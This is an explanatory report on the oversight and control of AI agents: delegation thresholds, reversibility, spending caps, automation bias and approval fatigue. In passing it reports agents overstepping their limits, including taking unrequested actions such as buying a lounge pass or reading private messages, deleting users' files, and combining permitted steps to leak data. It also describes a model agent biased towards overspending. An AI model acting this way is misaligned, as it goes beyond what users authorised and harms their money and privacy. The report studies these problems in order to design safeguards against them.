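An overseer can meet all four conditions for reviewing a system's mistakes and still come too late to prevent them. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, therefore separate control from oversight. They use "control" for operational measures that prevent failures, whether set up beforehand or carried out while the system runs. "Oversight" covers policy, governance and review after the event, and aims to detect failures, repair the damage or give people a reason to prevent the next one. For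 Ruth's dispenser, a maximum dose is control and a monthly review of its records is oversight. An alarm that alerts a nurse to an unusual dose is oversight that can prevent harm, but only if the nurse has some means of control.

The boundary between oversight and control depends partly on how one describes the system. An inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of a production line could be described as overseeing the machines or as part of a larger system that controls its own output. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to managers, but want them to document what the inspection is for and how it works.

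Control requires either clear limits set in advance or a person who can judge what is happening in time to act. Nobody can watch a car's fuel injectors and react to each movement, so engineers have to build in the limits. Oversight requires somebody who can detect failures and, if the aim is to repair the damage, a way to repair it. A bank that discovers a fraud soon enough can reverse the payment, but reviewing the dispenser's records won't mend Ruth's hip. The clinic could explain every mistake and accept the blame, but an active responsibility gap would remain if nobody had been able to stop the dose.

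A safeguard can also disappear when the use changes. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car designed on the assumption that a passenger can take over in heavy rain. The assumption fails when the car carries only children. Ruth's dispenser would have the same problem if the clinic gave it to a patient with dementia who couldn't use the "pause" button. Manheim and Homewood therefore want developers to argue, for each risk, why the measures are sufficient, rather than just say that there is a human in the loop. They also accept that some uses, such as a text-based adventure game, may need neither control nor oversight.

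### Trying to measure meaningful human control

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, tested whether researchers can measure meaningful human control in practice. They ran their experiment at the Dutch research organisation TNO in February 2021, when people feared that hospitals would run out of beds for COVID-19 patients. Twenty-one people with no medical background played doctors in a simulated emergency unit. Each round had 16 patients, three intensive-care beds and six ward beds, and the participants had to send everyone else home for treatment. They worked alone in the first round, then did three more in random order:

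- Advice: an AI agent gave statistics and a recommendation, but the participant decided.
- Divided work: the participant assigned some patients to the agent.
- Autonomy: the agent decided about every patient, using ethical guidelines and values the participant had stated beforehand.

Van den Bosch and colleagues measured three kinds of control. For *subjective control*, participants rated how much control they had felt and how content they were with a sample of the decisions. For *normative control*, the researchers counted how many decisions followed the guidelines, as judged by an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience. For *moral control*, they compared decisions with what each participant had said about prioritizing patients by age, gender, marital status or profession.

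Neither participants' ratings of their own control nor their contentment differed significantly between the arrangements. The abstract's conclusion that people could exercise more control with advice or divided work rests on other measures. The moral measure didn't work, because its scores were close to zero in every round, so participants' stated values had no detectable influence on the decisions. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that a few direct questions were a poor way to find out what people valued.

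The normative measure did differ between conditions. Overall, 54% of decisions followed the guidelines. The share was highest when participants divided the work with the agent and next highest when they took its advice. It did not differ significantly between the agent deciding alone and participants working alone. More simulated patients also survived when participants took advice or divided the work than when the agent decided everything.

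These results suggest that some arrangements worked better than others, but following guidelines is weak evidence of control. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that a team can follow guidelines by coincidence. They add that participants may sometimes have broken the guidelines on purpose, to keep an intensive-care bed free for sicker patients who might arrive later, though the experiment couldn't show whether anyone did. The nurse judged each patient separately and so couldn't have taken this into account. With 21 participants and one simple agent, the experiment also can't show which arrangement would be best in a hospital.

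A closer test of tracking would change a participant's reasons and check whether the decisions changed with them. For example, the researchers could tell participants halfway through that nurses now had priority, and count how many decisions changed accordingly. Testing tracing would require asking participants what they understood. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a study that applied both conditions in interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features. One result of the triage experiment is relevant to tracing. Participants felt less moral burden when the agent decided alone, even though it was using instructions and values they had given it. People who delegate more may become less aware that they are still responsible.

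### When delegation is legitimate

Somebody can be fully responsible for a system that should never have had the authority to act. Ruth's doctor could understand the agent perfectly and answer for everything it does, but have connected it to the dispenser without asking Ruth. Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation:

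- *Authorisation*: Ruth decides which tasks the agent may do, and can change her mind. Accepting a platform's general terms is not enough.
- *Bounded scope*: the agent's authority has clear limits, so permission to adjust one medicine doesn't grow into permission to adjust them all.
- *Intelligible oversight*: she can find out what the agent did, on what authority and why, without having to understand how the model works.
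- *Contestability*: she can interrupt, revise or refuse its actions, even when it has followed its instructions correctly.
- *Preservation of practical capacities*: repeated delegation doesn't wear away people's ability to supervise the agent and judge for themselves.

Authorisation and contestability give a role to the person who lives with the decision. Tracing doesn't guarantee them a role, because an engineer Ruth will never meet could satisfy it. Mateescu's conditions also cover what happens over time. Ruth's doctor may understand the agent very well in the first month but, after three years of letting it set doses, may no longer notice when a dose looks wrong.

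The evidence for such a decline is still thin. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people in which those who used AI tools more often showed weaker critical thinking, but the survey did not study delegation to agents and can't show which caused which. The proposed remedies, such as regular reviews and active confirmations, also take time, and a confirmation given without reading does not maintain anyone's skill. It might work better for Ruth's doctor to choose a dose herself every few months before looking at the agent's choice. She would keep some of her skill, and any disagreement would give her a reason to examine the agent's choices more closely.

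## Calculating when an AI should ask first

Even if Ruth has authorised her agent and her doctor understands it, somebody has to decide which actions it may take without asking. An agent that asks about everything saves her little work, and she may stop reading the questions, but if it never asks, nobody can catch its mistakes before it acts. The *delegation threshold* is the point at which the expected benefit of asking a human first outweighs the drawbacks, and a short formula can estimate it.

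Suppose the agent is about to buy Ruth a ticket to Lisbon. It can buy the ticket at once, or show her the booking and wait for her approval. Which is better depends on six quantities:

- e is the agent's error rate, here the chance that the booking is wrong.
- r is the share of errors that Ruth catches when she reviews them.
- H is the expected harm if a wrong booking goes through.
- c is the cost of asking, including her time and any delay.
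- q is the rate at which she blocks correct bookings.
- B is the benefit she loses when she does.

If the agent buys at once, the expected loss is e·H. If it asks, Ruth pays c whatever happens. She also misses some errors, which costs e·(1 − r)·H on average, and blocks some correct bookings, which costs (1 − e)·q·B. Asking is therefore better when

e·H > c + e·(1 − r)·H + (1 − e)·q·B

Subtracting e·(1 − r)·H from both sides gives the threshold:

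e·r·H > c + (1 − e)·q·B

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is what review costs.

For an action that somebody can partly reverse, H is an average of two results. Let d be the chance of noticing the mistake in time, u the cost of undoing it, and L the full loss if nobody does. Then

H = d·u + (1 − d)·L

### A worked example

Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time (e = 0.02), Ruth catches 60% of its errors (r = 0.6), and each question takes €2 worth of her time (c = 2). For now, also assume that she never blocks a correct booking (q = 0).

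If the ticket costs €500 and is non-refundable, a wrong booking loses all of it. Review prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × 500 = €6 of expected harm and costs €2, so the agent should ask. If Ruth can cancel for €5 and has a 95% chance of spotting a mistake before the deadline, H falls to €29.75. Review then prevents only about €0.36 of expected harm, so the agent should act without asking.

Now suppose the agent is paying €50,000 towards a flat. The bank will reverse a wrong transfer for €5, and the chance of noticing in time is still 95%. The 5% chance of not noticing in time brings H to about €2,505, and review prevents about €30 of harm. The agent should ask, even though the action is as reversible as the cheap booking.

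Finally, suppose that Ruth blocks one correct booking in ten (q = 0.1), and that each time the fare rises by €100 before she changes her mind (B = 100). This adds 0.98 × 0.1 × 100 = €9.80 to the cost of asking, so for the non-refundable ticket, asking now costs more than it saves.

| Action | Expected harm of an error (H) | Harm that review prevents | Cost of review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
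| Non-refundable €500 ticket | €500 | €6 | €2 | Ask |
| Refundable €500 ticket | €29.75 | €0.36 | €2 | Act |
| Reversible €50,000 transfer | €2,504.75 | €30.06 | €2 | Ask |
| Non-refundable €500 ticket, with 10% of correct bookings blocked | €500 | €6 | €11.80 | Act |

Rearranging the formula shows that the agent should ask when its error rate is above (c + q·B) / (r·H + q·B). For the non-refundable ticket, this threshold is about 0.7% if Ruth never blocks a correct booking, and 3.9% if she blocks one in ten. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time should therefore ask in the first case but not in the second.

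### When both choices carry high stakes

High stakes often raise B as well as H, so they don't by themselves show that a person should approve a decision. Suppose Ruth's blood pressure rises dangerously at night, and the agent can change her dose at once or wake her. A wrong change could seriously harm her, and so could blocking a correct one.

When the stakes are this high, the €2 for asking hardly matters. Asking then pays only if

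r / q > (1 − e)·B / (e·H)

If H and B are equal and the agent is wrong 2% of the time, Ruth has to be more than 49 times as likely to block a wrong change as a right one. If she catches 60% of wrong changes, she can block no more than about 1.2% of right ones, which is hard for somebody who has just woken up. If the agent is wrong 30% of the time, she only has to be more than about 2.3 times as likely.

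High stakes therefore favour human review only when an error would do much more harm than a missed opportunity, when the agent is often wrong, or when the reviewer can tell good actions from bad ones. The reviewer's ability to do this needs to be measured, and it depends on what the reviewer sees. If Ruth knows only what is in the agent's summary, r may be close to zero for exactly the errors that matter.

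### Earlier versions of the rule

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow described a simpler threshold from pattern recognition, the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains, the classifier should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. The delegation threshold reduces to this rule when the reviewer is perfect (r = 1 and q = 0), because the formula becomes e·H > c.

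*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the classifier's probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. Ruth's agent has the same weakness. If it estimates its error rate at 0.5% when the true rate is 2%, it will calculate that reviewing the non-refundable ticket prevents only €1.50 of harm, and buy it without asking.

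Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied similar reasoning to a personal assistant. His program at Microsoft, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. To choose between acting and doing nothing, Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes: the program acts or doesn't, and the user wants it to or doesn't. If x is the loss from acting when the user doesn't want it, and y the loss from failing to act when the user does, acting is better above the probability

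p* = x / (x + y)

For example, if taking an unwanted action does 3 units of harm and failing to take a wanted one does 1, p* is 75%. If the program can also ask, it needs two thresholds instead of one. Suppose a question does 0.3 units of harm whether or not the user wants the action. The program should then do nothing below 30%, ask between 30% and 90%, and act above 90%.

The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted action is worse when it interrupts somebody deep in other work, so the program should be surer before it acts. For somebody in a rush, failing to help is worse, which lowers the threshold. LookOut also let users set both thresholds, giving them some process control without making them approve each action. Horvitz's method accounted for mistakes in the user's answers within the overall value of asking. Separating r and q makes it easier to see when a question is worth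 little because the answer is unreliable.

### When several agents share one person

The €2 cost of asking can also vary. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that need information from the same person, who is available only some of the time. Each agent can ask, search its records for the answer, or do work that doesn't depend on it.

An agent with nothing else to do should often search before it asks. In one example, each period of delay carries a penalty of 1 and the person is available half the time. The agent should ask at once if the penalty for interrupting the person is 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if it is 8. An agent with other work may do better to ask sooner, because the answer may arrive while it is busy. An agent that asks early isn't necessarily less capable or less confident.

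Which question the person should answer first depends on all the other questions waiting. Suppose Ruth's flight agent has an urgent question, but the answer is probably in her old emails. Her shopping agent has a less urgent question, and the answer probably isn't in her emails. With only these two, she should answer the flight agent first. If a third agent then needs something that only she knows, it can be better to answer the shopping agent first, because the flight agent will probably find its own answer while she helps the other two.

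Wang and colleagues also propose a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18–31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so it is more useful for estimating c than for deciding whether review will catch mistakes. Still, it shows that c should include the delay a question causes to everything else waiting for Ruth's attention.

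### How reversible an action really is

The worked example also assumed that somebody knows d and u. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring things exactly as they were. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must need no one else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a message from a public page fails the third requirement if an outsider has read the message.

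Waghmare and Sufi sorted the tools that AI agents use into five classes by how well somebody could undo their effects. Of 203 tools that do more than read data, they placed 115 in the least recoverable class. These labels were drafts, and the share is very uncertain. One of them later rated 148 tools of all kinds, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 put the tool in a less recoverable class.

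Undoing an action can also do damage. In tests, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased changes that somebody else had made since. Undoing a mistake can therefore do more damage as time passes, even if the backup is perfect.

*POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree, and *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if making up for it would be prohibitively expensive. Simpler rules lose this detail. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent should ask if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. Under this rule, Ruth would have to approve every thank-you email because nobody can unsend one, even though a mistake would do her almost no harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) comes closer to the formula by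 rating reversibility and impact separately. It blocks some actions, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. Neither rule accounts for the correct actions that the person will block.

### The value of waiting

Before an irreversible act, an agent can also wait. Economists have studied this choice since *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered land that a developer could build on now or later, but could not restore to wilderness. If people may later learn what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has an extra benefit, called *quasi-option value*, because it keeps both choices open. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines this benefit as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the best choice available now.

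Suppose Ruth's agent suggests deleting an old folder, which would save her €12 in storage fees over the next year. There is a 2% chance that the folder holds family letters worth €500 to her. Deleting it now is worth 12 − 0.02 × 500 = €2 on average, and keeping it for good is worth €0, so deletion seems slightly better. But her sister knows what is in the folder and will be back next month. If Ruth waits, she can ask her sister and delete the folder if it holds no letters. There is a 98% chance of that, and she would still save €11. Waiting is therefore worth 0.98 × 11 = €10.78 on average, so the quasi-option value is 10.78 − 2 = €8.78.

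That depends on her sister knowing the answer. If nobody will learn anything in the next month, waiting just costs Ruth a month's storage. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever one decided about the land. This is often not true of medicine. Ruth may have to take a higher dose to find out whether it suits her, and then she could learn more from a small, closely watched increase than from waiting.

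Delay can also have irreversible effects. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where waiting may avoid wasted investment but allows irreversible warming. Ruth's cheap seat may also be gone while she decides. It is often best to make the action more reversible, for instance by moving the folder to a bin that empties after sixty days, or paying a small fee to hold the seat.

### Shared errors and catastrophes

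The calculation so far covers one agent taking one action, but thousands of households may use the same agent. Suppose it sets doses for 10,000 patients and is wrong 2% of the time. If its errors are independent, the number of patients who get a wrong dose will usually be close to 200. If all copies make the same mistakes, there is a 2% chance that all 10,000 patients get a wrong dose at once. The average is 200 in both cases, but hospitals can treat 200 people who have fainted far more easily than 10,000.

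Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much of this risk remains in a large group:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)·σ² / N + ρ·σ²

Here N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's errors, and ρ is the average correlation between different agents' errors. As N grows, the first part shrinks towards zero, but the second doesn't change. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, seven language models made trading decisions in 64 scenarios. For a single model, the part of these decisions not explained by the gap between price and true value had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over more models could not bring that variance below 0.010. The correlation was higher between more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. Trading is a special case, and they leave open whether the same holds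 elsewhere.

Evidence from other tasks supports this. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74–0.82, although some of the answers may have been in their training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make similar mistakes. So if a clinic uses a second model to check the first, r may be much lower than the second model's accuracy suggests.

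Shared errors can also make review cheaper. If a software change will affect 10,000 patients, a pharmacist can check it once. An hour of her time at €100 comes to one cent per patient, compared with €2 for asking each of them. An agent may therefore have a very good reason to ask about a new rule for setting doses, even if it has none to ask about an individual dose.

The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing €50,000 as equal to a certain loss of €500. Many people would pay more to avoid the first, especially if it would cost them their home. The formula can account for this by giving very large losses extra weight. Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out Ruth's savings of €20,000. With r = 0.6, review prevents €1.20 of expected harm, less than the €2 it costs. If she gives such a loss triple weight, the figure rises to €3.60 and the agent should ask.

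The probability of such rare errors is hard to estimate. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000, one needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, and few agents will have such a record for anything dangerous. This is a good reason to set firm limits on the worst an agent can do instead of relying on a tiny estimate of e. But if both acting and waiting could be catastrophic, the wish to avoid catastrophe is not a reason to choose one over the other.

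### Setting limits in advance

Ruth can calculate the six quantities once for each kind of action, rather than before every booking, and turn the answers into standing limits. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) calls the resulting set of pre-authorised actions a *delegation envelope*. An action is inside the envelope if it fits the task, relies on acceptable evidence, uses a permitted method, and is within the agent's authority. The agent acts alone inside the envelope and asks at the boundary. Outside it, the agent refers the matter to somebody else or does nothing.

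Their example is an agent that rebooks business trips. Seat information must be less than 15 minutes old for the agent to rely on it. The agent may act alone on domestic trips in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200. For international trips or larger increases, it must get approval. Even within these limits, the agent may hold a fare but not buy the ticket.

An agent often can't be certain that an action passes all four tests, so Armesto and Kolb require it to be more confident the more severe the action is. This is sensible for questions of authority, but the night-time dose example shows why severity alone is a poor guide to when review will improve the result. They have not yet tested their proposed framework.

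Checking each step separately isn't enough, because an agent may combine permitted steps into something that nobody would permit. A company might let the same employee draft and approve payments, but not both for the same payment. Similarly, an AI agent may do no harm by reading private files or fetching a web page, but doing both can leak data. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that covers such sequences on records of 2,158 agent runs. Under this rule, the agent would have asked for approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a specific action, compared with 18 under a rule that required approval before any change. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the sequence rule required 1,904 approvals, nine more than the simpler rule. But it caught the 11 additional attacks only because it treated web pages as a possible leak, and replaying old records can't show what people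 would have approved.

A cap is the simplest limit, and Ruth can use the threshold formula to set one. With the numbers for the non-refundable ticket and q = 0, asking is worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds c / (e·r), or about €167. She could let the agent spend up to that amount per booking without asking. She would also need a monthly limit, because the per-booking cap alone would allow fifty bad bookings at €160 each.

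Caps are also useful when the agent's goals differ from the user's. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study an AI that knows the right action but prefers a higher one. Say the right fare for Ruth's trip is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €1,000, and her agent always wants to spend €200 more than that. The best cap is then €800. It reduces overspending on fairly expensive trips, at the price of sometimes ruling out a ticket she really needs. In general, with amounts on a scale from 0 to 1, the best cap is

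1 − √(b² + σ²)

where b is the AI's average bias and σ² measures how uncertain the user is about it. If the agent's bias is equally likely to be €50 or €350, the average is still €200 but the best cap falls to €750. Ruth should therefore tighten the cap when she understands the agent less well, even if she doesn't think it is more biased.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, one cap does at least as well as any set of options that depends on what the AI reports about itself. The assumptions are that no possible bias is larger than the cap, that harm grows with the square of the error, and that the AI always errs in the same direction. A cap would not stop an agent from giving Ruth too little medicine, so the dispenser would also need a minimum dose.

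### Which features of a task matter

Envelopes and caps should differ between tasks. Tomašev and colleagues list task features that help to decide how, and many of these features correspond to a term in the formula.

| Feature of the task | What it mainly changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity and uncertainty | e | A trip with four connections can go wrong in more ways |
| Duration | e | With a 1% chance of error per step, a task of 50 steps has about a 40% chance of at least one |
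| Context needed | e | The agent doesn't know that Ruth felt faint on Tuesday |
| Subjectivity | e and r | Only Ruth can judge whether a toast sounds like her |
| Ease of checking | r and d | A wrong date is easy to spot, a poor choice of medicine is not |
| Reversibility | d and u | A hotel with free cancellation |
| Criticality | L, and often B | Medicine compared with a restaurant booking |

Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permission for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. In areas such as healthcare, they want permission to last only as long as the task and, where appropriate, to require a person's approval. They would give trusted agents more freedom and impose spending caps and mandatory oversight on those with a poor or short record. They would skip these arrangements for the most trivial tasks, because negotiating and checking would take more effort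 than the task is worth.

The same features determine what should happen after a failure. If the failed step is reversible, the system can give the work to another agent automatically. If it is irreversible and critical, the system should stop at once or call a person.

An agent may also pass work to a second agent, which passes part of it to a third. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for such chains, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. The threshold formula has no equivalent because it assumes someone has already decided who is responsible.

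### What the sum leaves out

The formula adds up costs and benefits even when they fall on different people. Suppose the agent wants to delete old tax records that belong to Ruth's husband, and a mistake would cost him €100. At the earlier error rates, review prevents an average of €1.20 of harm to him and takes €2 worth of Ruth's time. Under the formula, the agent should therefore delete the records without review, which saves Ruth time but leaves her husband with the risk.

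Changing the weights doesn't fully solve this problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on economic theory to argue that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on individuals' own assessments of their well-being. People have to make collective judgements about which values to pursue, and the result inevitably conflicts with some people's values. The paper also compares an agent's instructions to a contract, which can never cover every situation. Ruth may not have thought about her husband's records when she set the limits.

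Whoever sets the threshold may not bear the loss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks the organisations that deploy agents to decide when to intervene according to their context and risk tolerance. But a clinic that saves money on review may tolerate more risk than a patient who could break a hip. Tomašev and colleagues worry that only richer users will be able to afford strong checks, and want a minimum level of reliability for everyone.

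A favourable calculation can't replace consent. A clinic can't justify giving Ruth a medicine she has refused by showing that the expected benefit exceeds the harm. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which extends Horvitz's comparison to modern agents, rules out external actions when the agent doesn't know whether it has authorisation, but still lets it ask for permission. A law can likewise require a person's approval whatever the calculation favours. Even explicit permission has limits because, as Armesto and Kolb note, an action can be authorised under an unjust policy.

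People may also want to contest a decision after the agent has made it. Letting them do so can make the decision more reversible, which is a factor in the formula, but a person can have a right to object even when the decision turns out to be correct. Tomašev and colleagues propose a dispute period in which the client who delegated a task can challenge the result by putting up a deposit. That would protect Ruth if she had the money, but not her husband, who never delegated anything. He would have a real chance to object only if the agent told him about the deletion while he could still get his records back.

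## Whether human review and agents' questions work

The delegation threshold depends on a reviewer catching a fair share of mistakes and on the agent stopping to ask when it should. Researchers have tested both assumptions, and neither can be taken for granted.

### Why people stop checking

People tend to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described this *automation bias* in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that the bias leads to. Ruth's doctor would make an error of commission if she approved a higher dose despite a note that Ruth had fainted, and an error of omission if she did nothing about the fainting because the agent raised no alert.

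Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, treat this bias as part of a wider "control problem": people who supervise a reliable machine become complacent, rely on it too much or hesitate to contradict it. Drawing on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, they divide the problem into four parts:

- *Capacity*: the machine may work faster, or weigh more factors, than a person can follow. Nobody can check high-frequency financial trades as they happen.
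- *Attention*: even a motivated person can watch a display on which little happens for only about half an hour.
- *Attitude*: the supervisor comes to assume that the machine is infallible and stops looking.
- *Currency*: skills fade without use, so the person who has to take over may no longer know how.

Reviewers' attitude becomes more of a problem as the machine gets better, up to the point where it hardly makes mistakes at all. People catch a larger share of an unreliable system's failures because they expect them. If the dispenser chose a wrong dose every third day, Ruth's doctor would check every dose. If it does so every fifty days, she gets used to pressing "yes" during the seven weeks between errors.

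Zerilli and colleagues think nobody can cure this tendency, only work around it. One way is to use the machine only once it makes considerably fewer errors than a good human expert, so that unthinking approval does little harm. Another is to split the task, giving the machine only the parts it does that well and leaving the person real work on the rest. They also accept tools so plainly imperfect that nobody trusts them blindly, but only where the tool can use information that people can't, such as statistical patterns in large databases.

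Automation bias can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. However, the suggestions did not come from a real AI system, and a product that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably soon lose its users' trust.

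In a trial of a real system, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists' accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations. That share covers all observations, including the many in which the advice was presumably right, whereas Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram figures cover only the cases in which it was wrong, so the same doctors could produce both results. The mammogram figures are a better guide to what a reviewer adds, though the 0.6% better reflects how much harm a tool does overall.

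Reviewers do worse when an answer is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people then defer to the AI more, and that explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong answers. Reviewers also differ in how they use AI advice. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) had 810 people sort nutrition facts from myths. Participants could choose to see ChatGPT's verdicts and explanations. Those who tend to leave decisions to others were more likely to look at the verdicts and spent less time on the explanations, so the people most eager to delegate may be among the least careful reviewers.

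### Whether people and AI do better together

Having a person review an AI's decisions can make them less accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and to gain when creating content. In one case cited in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. The AI's help made people much more accurate, but they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

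The loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022–23, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, but it returned in their October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*. For the update, they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. The differences below are in standard deviations, and by convention 0.5 counts as medium-sized.

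| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis, mostly older AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two analyses cover different tasks, so these figures don't show that teamwork got worse. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update include a test of the AI alone. The results also vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular job, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of their agents' work. Still, the pattern is the same with two generations of technology, and it fits the randomised trials with doctors that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

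*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people who worked with an AI interactively improved by 16–24 percentage points over people alone, which is consistent with what Vaccaro and colleagues found. In a second set of data, where the AI only gave advice, the combination of person and AI gained nothing on the questions the AI got wrong, which are the only ones that need a reviewer.

So when the AI is clearly better at a decision, a person who can overrule it gains process control but may lose outcome control. The exceptions depend on how people and AI combine their work. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems did best, because people and AI made different mistakes that cancelled out. This works only while their mistakes differ, and a doctor who reads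 the AI's answer first may adopt its mistakes.

One remedy is to make the reviewer commit to an answer before she sees the AI's. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke discuss this kind of deliberate friction in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, but doubt that it is enough, because she still has to make sense of an analysis she took no part in. They would rather leave more of the analysis to her. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. This supports Zerilli and colleagues' advice to split the work, though the studies that split it may also have differed in other ways.

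### Approval fatigue

Agents also make human review harder by asking for approval so often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who must repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accept 93% of its requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because those requests may have deserved approval. More worryingly, only 3 of the 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read such requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away.

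*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request gave too little information to judge (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not what it will delete. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, people also keep approving out of habit or because they have a deadline, so a run of approvals isn't good evidence of trust. Ruth might have approved her agent's last fifty requests because she was busy, so the agent could be wrong to conclude that she no longer wants to be asked.

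Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because people approve things they never asked for even in a short session. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry went through a simulated day where an agent attempted 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the participant's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those an AI reviewer passed on to them. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

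| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| An AI reviewer approves some and passes on the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

People who set their own rules got the least protection, mainly because they avoided deciding. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and when the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two thirds of the time. All three groups reported a high sense of control, including the one that blocked the least.

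Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that reviewed every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. Also, nobody's money or messages were at risk, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later than the others. But the experiment provides the kind of numbers needed for the delegation threshold. People who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions and 6% of the requested ones.

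### What people do with deployed agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data from real use, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, in which people stop approving each action and instead watch and intervene when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, they move from human review to supervision.

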